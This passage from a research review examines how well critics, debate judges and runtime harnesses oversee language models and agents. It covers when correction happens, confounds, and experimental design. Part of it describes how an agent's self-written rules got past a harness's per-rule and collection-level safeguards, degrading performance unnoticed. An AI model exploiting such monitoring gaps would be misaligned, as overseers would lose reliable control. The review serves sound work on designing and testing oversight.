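Accumulation is easier to inspect when an agent changes its written instructions and its weights stay fixed. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built software that monitors an agent for signs of failure and lets the agent propose a rule to avoid repeating it. Where possible, the software then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two "protected" ones, which contain behaviour that worked before. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises at least one failed session's score by 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 and lowers no measured score by 0.05 or more.

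Replay led to the rejection of 383 rules across 16 runs with four models. Of these, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. An overseer who checked only whether each rule fixed the original failure would have accepted all 211. The number of harmful rules could be higher, since the software checked so few protected sessions. But some of the 211 may have been harmless, because an agent can do worse on a second attempt by chance. Replaying the same sessions without the new rule would show how often this happens.

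Passing the test did not guarantee a good set of rules. On AppWorld, a test of long tasks across several applications, GPT-5.6 Luna began with an advantage of 0.017 over the same model without the software. By the last quarter of the tasks, it was 0.016 behind. Over the same period, its average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. There are several ways in which rules that each look acceptable can produce this result:

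- Small losses add up. If each of the 57 extra rules lowered the score by only 0.0006, together they would account for the whole decline. A test that ignores drops below 0.05 can't detect such losses.
- Rules can conflict. One might tell an agent to confirm every refund with the customer first, and another to contact customers only after the refund is complete. Either works alone, but an agent that follows both can't issue a refund. Thirteen rules form 78 pairs, while 70 form 2,415.
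- More rules compete for attention. The agent looks up rules as it works, and by the end it was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the agent without them.

Tayebati and colleagues can't tell whether conflict or competition for attention caused the decline. They attribute it to the collection as a whole because every rule had passed individually, but a rule that passed could still be harmful on its own in situations the test didn't include. The decline may also be partly chance, since it was the clearest of five such trends. In a similar run with GPT-5.6 Terra, the collection grew from 10 to 47 rules without a clear loss. The result is stronger evidence that approving rules individually can't guarantee a good collection than that large collections usually get worse.

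The software had a second safeguard, which retested the accumulated rules together on stored cases. The team gives three reasons why it missed the decline. The stored cases came only from earlier failures, whereas the decline was spread over all tasks. The average loss was smaller than the 0.05 drop that triggers an alarm. Finally, replaying an old case may not reproduce how the agent searches a much larger set of rules. Better control would require regular tests of all the rules together on a representative sample of new tasks.

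Runs with the oversight software took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait after every turn for the software to finish evaluating its work. Total spending rose by 72%. The average task score was higher with the software in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically clear.

Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepts every rule immediately and relies on the later test of the whole collection to detect the damage. They call this their main missing comparison. It would be especially informative about timing because written rules are easy to remove, so late correction might work well if someone can identify the harmful ones. Late correction couldn't undo irreversible actions the agent had already taken, however.

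### Feedback during training or afterwards

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) make the closest comparison of the two in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They first trained a better verifier. A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but it does better when it can compare the solution with a correct one. So they used two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, saw the correct solution and wrote a verdict and comments on the attempt. The other, the student, saw only the attempt and learned to respond as the teacher would. After training, the student checked attempts without seeing correct solutions.

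Qwen3-8B then revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. Accuracy soon stopped rising with an untrained verifier but kept improving with the trained one. On maths problems that the model initially solved less than 20% of the time, the final score was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On science questions that it had never solved in earlier tests, the scores were 21.0% and 2.1%, respectively.

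Part of the benefit came from the comments. When the team supplied perfect verdicts, so that only the comments varied, comments from an untrained verifier raised maths accuracy by 5.2 points over just telling the model that it was wrong. Comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. At equal compute, revising with the trained verifier also beat choosing among independent answers for two of three generators. The third had been trained only to give good first answers, not to use feedback.

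Next, Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator to revise with the verifier's comments and rewarded it for correct final answers. Even without the verifier, the accuracy of its first answers also rose, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest maths problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the others. The same amount of extra training without feedback brought no gain.

A further version used the model's own comments, without a specially trained verifier. Averaged over both groups of problems, this gives four conditions:

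| Generator's training | First answer, no feedback | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revision with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |

The score was 29.8% with feedback only during training and 30.4% with feedback only afterwards. This in-loop gap of −0.6 points is too small to distinguish from zero with about 300 problems. Using feedback at both stages added 15.7 points, slightly more than the two separate gains combined, so the two seem to complement each other. Training with feedback is done once, whereas later feedback can require up to 20 extra rounds for every question.

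The experiment included only one round of this training, so it can't show whether the gap changes over generations. Its later feedback also corrected the trained model's answers and left the model itself unchanged. The other studies offer less evidence about timing:

| Study | What depth counts | Main comparison | Any correction after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Training steps | The same kind of training without a critic | No |
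| Elasky and colleagues | No training | A judge without a critic | No |
| Zhang | Training generations | Random selection and weaker filters | No |
| *Beyond Model Collapse* | One training generation | Unchecked data | No |
| Yi and colleagues | Training generations | Unfiltered retraining | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Training generations | Continued training and partial versions of the method | No |
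| Tayebati and colleagues | Accumulated rules | The same agent without the software | No |
| Wu and Raghunathan | One round of training, then refinement rounds | Longer ordinary training, and feedback only afterwards | Yes, of answers only |

Zhang's experiment could also test correction of the model itself by adding a model that trains on unfiltered solutions for four rounds and on strictly filtered ones in the fifth. This model would receive as many filtered solutions in total as the model that had the filter throughout. Comparing the two after different numbers of rounds would show whether a late correction can still remove what the earlier generations learned.

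## Designs that separate information from mechanism

Adding a late filter to Zhang's experiment would isolate the effect of timing only if the filter made the same checks as the correction during generation and had access to the same answers. Several well-known results on correction turned out to depend on such differences, usually because one condition had information that the other lacked.

### Correct answers that decide when to stop

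Some early papers on self-correction reported large gains from having a model review its own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The review ended as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With up to two rounds of review, the percentages of correct answers were:

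| Model and test | First answer | Review stops at a correct answer | Review without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Review made both models worse when it was done without the correct answers. In the mathematical model of repeated rounds, stopping at a correct answer sets the break rate (how often a round turns a correct answer into a wrong one) to zero, so extra rounds look harmless no matter how many there are.

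Another weakness of the common-sense questions is that they are multiple choice. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that each rejection removes an option, so even a very simple program that never repeats an answer can find the right one. Guessing at random among four options, without repeats, would be right 25% of the time on the first attempt and 75% of the time within three.

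Huang and colleagues also tested debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on school maths. Two rounds of debate, which required nine responses, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Earlier work had compared debate with a vote among only three responses.

The wording of the first prompt mattered too. One writing task in the Self-Refine experiments required the model to use all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback clearly said so. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with that prompt, the share of concepts used rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after correction. With a clear first prompt, the share was 81.8% before correction and fell to 75.1% afterwards. The feedback had been supplying part of the task description, so the original gain came from added information rather than from revision.

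These models are from 2023, and some later ones gain from reviewing their work, as o3-mini did when it repeatedly refined an answer. The size of the losses is therefore out of date, but the same three confounds can inflate results for any model.

### The verdict and the comment

A critic's message contains a verdict on whether the work is wrong and a comment on what is wrong with it. Stechly and colleagues tested the two separately. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each of 100 puzzles of four kinds. It had to combine four numbers to make 24 in the Game of 24, give linked points different colours in graph colouring, and plan how to rearrange blocks in Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld was the same as Blocksworld but with the meaning of the actions obscured.

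Either GPT-4 reviewed its own solutions, or a sound verifier did, meaning a program that always judges a solution correctly. The verifier either said only that a solution was wrong or also named the first error. In a last condition, the generator got no message at all and just tried afresh until the verifier accepted a solution. The percentages solved were:

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Verifier, "wrong" only | Verifier, first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts |
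|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 was a poor verifier mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test on graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. With the sound verifier, starting afresh often worked about as well as revising with feedback, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from making enough guesses and reliably recognising a good one.

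The study also describes the differences between levels of feedback as very small, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error solved 27 more puzzles in 100 than a bare "wrong", far more than chance would produce. It also beat 25 fresh attempts, which solved 72%. Comments can therefore matter a great deal on some tasks, and an experiment needs a bare-rejection arm to find out whether they do. The study covers many refinement rounds and several kinds of feedback, but the verifier always acts on complete solutions, so the results provide no evidence about when to correct.

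### Judges who can't read the text

Early debate experiments often made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding information from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could show the judges quotations, which software checked against the story. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% alone to 76% after a debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%.

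These are large gains, but a model judge that read the story scored about 93%, so the debate may have helped mainly by passing on parts of the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine sets of 128 questions, including three sets with a text hidden from the judge. With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the text worked better. Without one, as in maths and logic questions, the benefit mostly disappeared. Of the two judges that were somewhat weaker than the debaters, GPT-3.5 improved slightly and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change. This is fairly strong evidence that much of the original gain came from the information that debate gave the judge.

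Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn of debate and three. Khan and colleagues varied timing by letting some human judges comment after each of three rounds, while others read only the finished transcript. The two groups had identical accuracy. Their information was well matched, because both had seen all three rounds when they decided. But the result may not carry over to correction, because a judge's comments steer an argument between two fixed positions and don't repair anything that later work builds on.

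Later work found that the overseer's own knowledge is a less obvious source of information. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable model. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the original success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy needs no skill at catching the model's errors, and it will work less well as models come to know more than their overseers.

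Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people for questions requiring specialist knowledge, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers before they chatted with it had no overall advantage, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

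### Borrowed critiques and identical errors

Two newer controls change one property of the feedback or the error and leave the rest alone. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a 14-billion-parameter model answer a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answer, and the larger model revise it. They ran up to 16 such chains per question and counted a question as solved if any of the final answers was right. To see how much the critique itself mattered, they also gave every first answer the same borrowed critique, taken from one of the chains on that question. They either picked it at random or chose one that had turned a wrong answer right ("best") or a right answer wrong ("worst"), where there was one. With 16 chains, the percentages solved were:

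| Critique used in the revision | Hard science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Written for this answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Best | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Random | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Worst | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On the science questions, critiques written for the answer being revised raised scores by 6.6 points, while random critiques, written for other answers to the same question, raised them by 3.5. On the instruction test, the gains were 12.9 and 10.7 points, so random critiques kept more than four fifths of the benefit. Even the worst critiques kept most of it. Much of this may come from a second try or a reminder to reread the instructions. Random critiques aren't a complete placebo, though, because they address the same question and can contain useful hints.

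The smaller differences are less reliable. With one chain there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst arms should be identical, but they scored 73.8%, 71.3% and 68.3% on the instruction test. Either repeated runs vary by several points or the selection didn't work as described.

The comparison with no critique also doesn't account for the two answers from the larger model in each chain. With 16 answers in total on the science questions, eight chains solved 86.4% and plain sampling solved 83.8%. With eight answers in total, plain sampling was ahead, by 81.3% to 77.3%. Matching the total number of answers isn't quite fair either, because plain sampling then gets twice as many final answers. The experiment also tests only a single round, since no chain builds on another.

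Pan, Phang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, separately varied the strength of the model that writes code, the one that gives feedback and the one that revises the code. They found that weaker models sometimes gave feedback as useful as that of stronger ones.

The other control varies where an error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same error either in a model's own output or in its input, as though someone else had made it. If the model corrects the error less often in its own output, the error's difficulty can't be the reason. The paper calls this weakness the "self-correction blind spot".

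The timing of a correction is easily confounded with whether the text being corrected is in the model's output or its input. A checker that interrupts a model at line 3 and lets it continue leaves the earlier lines in the model's own output. A reviewer who returns the finished calculation usually does so in a new message, so the whole calculation becomes input. If a model corrected 40% of the errors in its own output and 60% of the errors in its input, late correction would look 20 percentage points better even if timing made no difference.

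### Crossing timing, information and depth

The following design combines these controls, though none of the papers proposes it as a whole. Depth, d, is the number of refinement rounds and is set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. For each task, all runs start from the same first draft, which the generator revises d times before making one closing revision. In some runs an in-loop critic comments before the first revision, and in others an after-the-fact critic comments before the closing one. Both kinds of run contain d + 1 revisions and at most one comment, but the early comment can influence every revision, while the late comment can influence only the last.

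Each critic has either limited information (only the current draft) or full information (the whole record so far, including the working, tool results and any earlier drafts). Every critic is the same model with the same instructions and length limit. A critic may decline to comment, in which case the generator revises without help. The generator receives every draft as input, which keeps the location of errors constant.

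Three kinds of control show where any leverage comes from:

- The no-oversight arm stops after d revisions.
- The placebo arm makes the closing revision as well, but without any comment. In an agent's run it would instead restart from the same step, as in *ReplayRCA*.
- The bare-rejection arms tell the generator at either time that the draft needs another look, without giving reasons. In the clinical experiment by Chen and colleagues, this did almost nothing, but on other tasks it may do more.

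The design needs fewer revisions than it appears to because many arms share drafts. One unassisted run of nine revisions supplies the no-oversight and placebo scores at all four depths. Each of the three early arms (limited, full and bare rejection) needs its own run of nine revisions, and each of the three late arms needs one extra revision at each depth. The total is 9 + 27 + 12 = 48 revisions per task.

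Equal numbers of revisions don't guarantee equal computation, however. In the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) argues that a method that can return to its errors should be compared at a matched budget of tokens or time, because it gets opportunities that a single pass doesn't. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* makes a similar recommendation for self-improving systems and adds that researchers should count total cost separately. Here, a late critic with the full record at depth 8 has to read nine drafts, while an early critic reads only one. Limiting both to the same amount of reading would remove the information that the experiment is about, so it is better to report the difference than to equalise it.

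### A worked example

Suppose the design gives these percentages of correct answers at depth 4:

| When the critic acts | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Afterwards | 60 | 68 |
| In-loop | 63 | 74 |

An experiment might compare an in-loop critic that has the full record with a late reviewer who sees only the draft. The raw gap is 74 − 60 = 14 points. One can get from 60 to 74 in two ways:

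Information first: (68 − 60) + (74 − 68) = 8 + 6

Mechanism first: (74 − 63) + (63 − 60) = 11 + 3

In the first calculation, information accounts for 8 points and mechanism for 6. In the second, information accounts for 11 and mechanism for 3. The results differ because acting early is worth 3 points with limited information and 6 with full information. That difference of 3 is the interaction, and it belongs to both factors together. Averaging the two orders gives 9.5 points for information and 4.5 for mechanism, but this is only a convention. Publishing all four scores lets readers make the comparison that fits their situation.

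In many real comparisons, the live critic instead sees less than the critic that reviews afterwards. The raw gap is then 63 − 68 = −5 points. The same four scores can thus make in-loop oversight look 14 points better or 5 points worse.

The controls split up the leverage in a similar way. Suppose the score is 54 without oversight, 56 with the placebo, 58 with an early bare rejection and 59 with a late one. The late critic with limited information has a leverage of 6 points, of which 2 come from the extra revision, 3 from the prompt to look again and only 1 from the comment. The in-loop critic with full information has a leverage of 20 points, 16 of them from the comment.

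Full information may help because the critic lacks the decisive evidence under limited access, or because it has the evidence in both cases but overlooks it when access is limited. Huang describes three tests that can distinguish these explanations for a model that answers from documents: supplying a verified passage directly, replacing it with a plausible false one, and moving it within an otherwise identical prompt. Similarly, an experimenter could give the critic the single tool result that exposes the error. If a critic with limited access then does as well as one with the full record, the problem was finding the evidence.

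### Testing whether the gap changes with depth

To test whether the advantage of acting early grows with depth, one needs the change in the in-loop gap between two depths. With depths 1 and 8 and the same information for both critics, this is

Δ = [Q_in(8) − Q_after(8)] − [Q_in(1) − Q_after(1)]

Since every task goes through all four conditions, one can calculate this quantity for each task separately, scoring a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The estimate is the average over tasks. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the task values divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of δ, a rough rule is

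n ≈ 7.84 σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the task values. Suppose the two timings lead to different outcomes on 30% of tasks at each depth. The variance of each gap is then about 0.3, and the variance of the change is about 0.6 if the two depths are independent. Shared drafts would probably make it somewhat lower. The required numbers are:

| Change in the gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 470 |
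| 5 points | 1,900 |
| 3 points | 5,200 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If each condition used different tasks and accuracy was about 65%, detecting a 5-point change would take about 2,900 tasks per condition, or more than 11,000 in all. Running each task several times also reduces the number of tasks needed, to the extent that results vary because the generator answers differently each time. If that explains all the variation, running each task four times per condition would cut 1,900 tasks to about 470, with the same total number of runs.

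Existing experiments are far smaller than this. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used 128 tasks for each set of questions, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more. With the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA*, the change would have to be at least about 28 points. Detecting the 3-point interaction between information and timing in the worked example would also take about 5,200 tasks.

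Suppose that 1,900 tasks give a gap of 3 points at depth 1 and 8 points at depth 8. The change is 5 points, with a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a margin, the smallest change that would matter, before the experiment and requiring the entire interval to lie beyond it. With a margin of 2 points, this result would show that the gap grows, but not that it grows by enough to matter. Evidence that the gap is constant would require an interval entirely between −2 and 2, not just one that includes zero.

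Yu and colleagues developed their rule to test whether methods that improve reasoning make models less factual. None of the 58 sources they checked had a matched comparison that established this trade-off. The rule also suits oversight, because a critic can repair more errors while breaking more correct answers. An experiment can set one margin for repairs and another for broken answers, and require the evidence to clear both.

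The design includes two middle depths because the gap may rise and then fall, as it did in the mathematical model, and comparing only depths 1 and 8 could miss this. Testing each neighbouring pair of depths means three tests instead of one, which calls for a stricter significance threshold and more tasks, so it is sensible to name one main comparison in advance.

### What the design can't match

Even when both critics get the full record, the late critic sees more, because the in-loop critic can't see work that doesn't exist yet. Limiting their information doesn't remove the difference, since the in-loop critic still reads the first draft and the late critic reads a later one. Two extra experimental arms can be used to measure how much this matters.

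In one design, the critic comments on the first draft, but the software delivers the comment only before the final revision. This keeps the comment the same whether it is delivered early or late. But a late comment may refer to a line the generator has since rewritten, so a poor result could mean that the comment was outdated rather than that late correction is weak.

In the other arm, the critic reads a finished unassisted run, and the software goes back and delivers the critic's comment before the first revision. The diagnosing models in *ReplayRCA* had this kind of hindsight. No live overseer could have it, so this arm estimates how much the missing information would help, not how well a real system would perform.

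A correction also changes what the generator produces next. After an early comment, the later drafts contain different errors from those the late critic sees, so one can't compare the two critics on the same mistake in the eighth draft. This difference is one way timing affects the results, so removing it would remove part of the effect. But it also means that comparing only the runs in which each critic commented would be unfair, because the late critic comments on errors that survived eight revisions, which are probably harder than average. A fair analysis includes every task in every arm, whether or not the critic commented.

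### Ways to measure the wrong gap

Scores near 100% limit the possible gap. If late correction reaches 96%, in-loop correction can lead by at most 4 points. Suppose late correction scores 60% and in-loop correction 70% at depth 1, and they score 90% and 95% at depth 8. The gap halves from 10 points to 5, but in-loop correction leaves 25% fewer errors than late correction at depth 1 and 50% fewer at depth 8, so its relative advantage doubles. Harder tasks reduce this problem, provided that researchers pick them using separate runs. Otherwise, tasks that scored low by chance will tend to score higher later, which would look like improvement.

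An experiment can use correct answers in less obvious ways than through a stopping rule. Jin and colleagues used them to choose the best and worst critiques, and their training method also keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct. This is legitimate in an experiment, but the result then applies to a weak critic with an answer key. A simple precaution is to list every point where the software uses the correct answers and to allow their use only in the final scoring.

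Stopping rules can differ between arms even when no correct answers are available. If the in-loop run stops when the critic approves a draft, while the other run always continues to round 8, the in-loop run has fewer chances to spoil a good draft. All arms should therefore make the same number of revisions. If early stopping is part of the method, it needs a separate arm, with the same stopping rule for correction during generation and afterwards.

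An experiment that includes only failures cannot reveal false alarms, so the sample should also contain tasks that the generator would have got right. The results should count repaired and broken answers separately. GPT-4's performance on the colouring puzzles shows how severe the false alarm problem can be, and averages over a mixed set of tasks could hide it. The design gives each critic only one chance to comment because more chances would also mean more false alarms.

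Finally, the judge that scores the results may share the critic's errors. If both accept the same faulty argument, a comment that introduces it will count as an improvement. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that this is hardest to notice in tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. Nobody can write a sound verifier for such tasks, so a model can seem as good a critic as any other. Where there are no tests or reference answers, people can score a random sample without knowing which arm each answer came from. Comparing their scores with the judge's can show whether the judge favours one of the timings.

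### The search for a complete study

The nearest experiments each have some of the parts:

| Study | Both timings? | Matched information? | Several depths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Yes, but for questions and not corrections | Yes, when the judge decides | No, three rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | No | Varied, with and without the text | Yes, one and three turns |
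| Canale and Soulis | Yes | Partly, for one model with hindsight | No results by depth |
| Andrade and colleagues | Yes | No, the early check sees less | Only for judging finished runs |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Yes, for reminders | No | Only for late review |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Yes, in training or afterwards | The same kind of feedback, but not fully matched | No, one round of training |

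None of the closest experiments described here compares correction during generation with correction afterwards, using matched information, at several numbers of refinement rounds. These experiments don't come from a systematic search of the literature, so a complete study may exist elsewhere.

The experiment by Andrade and colleagues may be the easiest to extend because it already uses the same verifier at both times. The extension would need an equal number of checks in each condition, a late check that uses only the early part of the run, and long tasks that agents can complete. If agents nearly always fail, there is almost no gap to measure.
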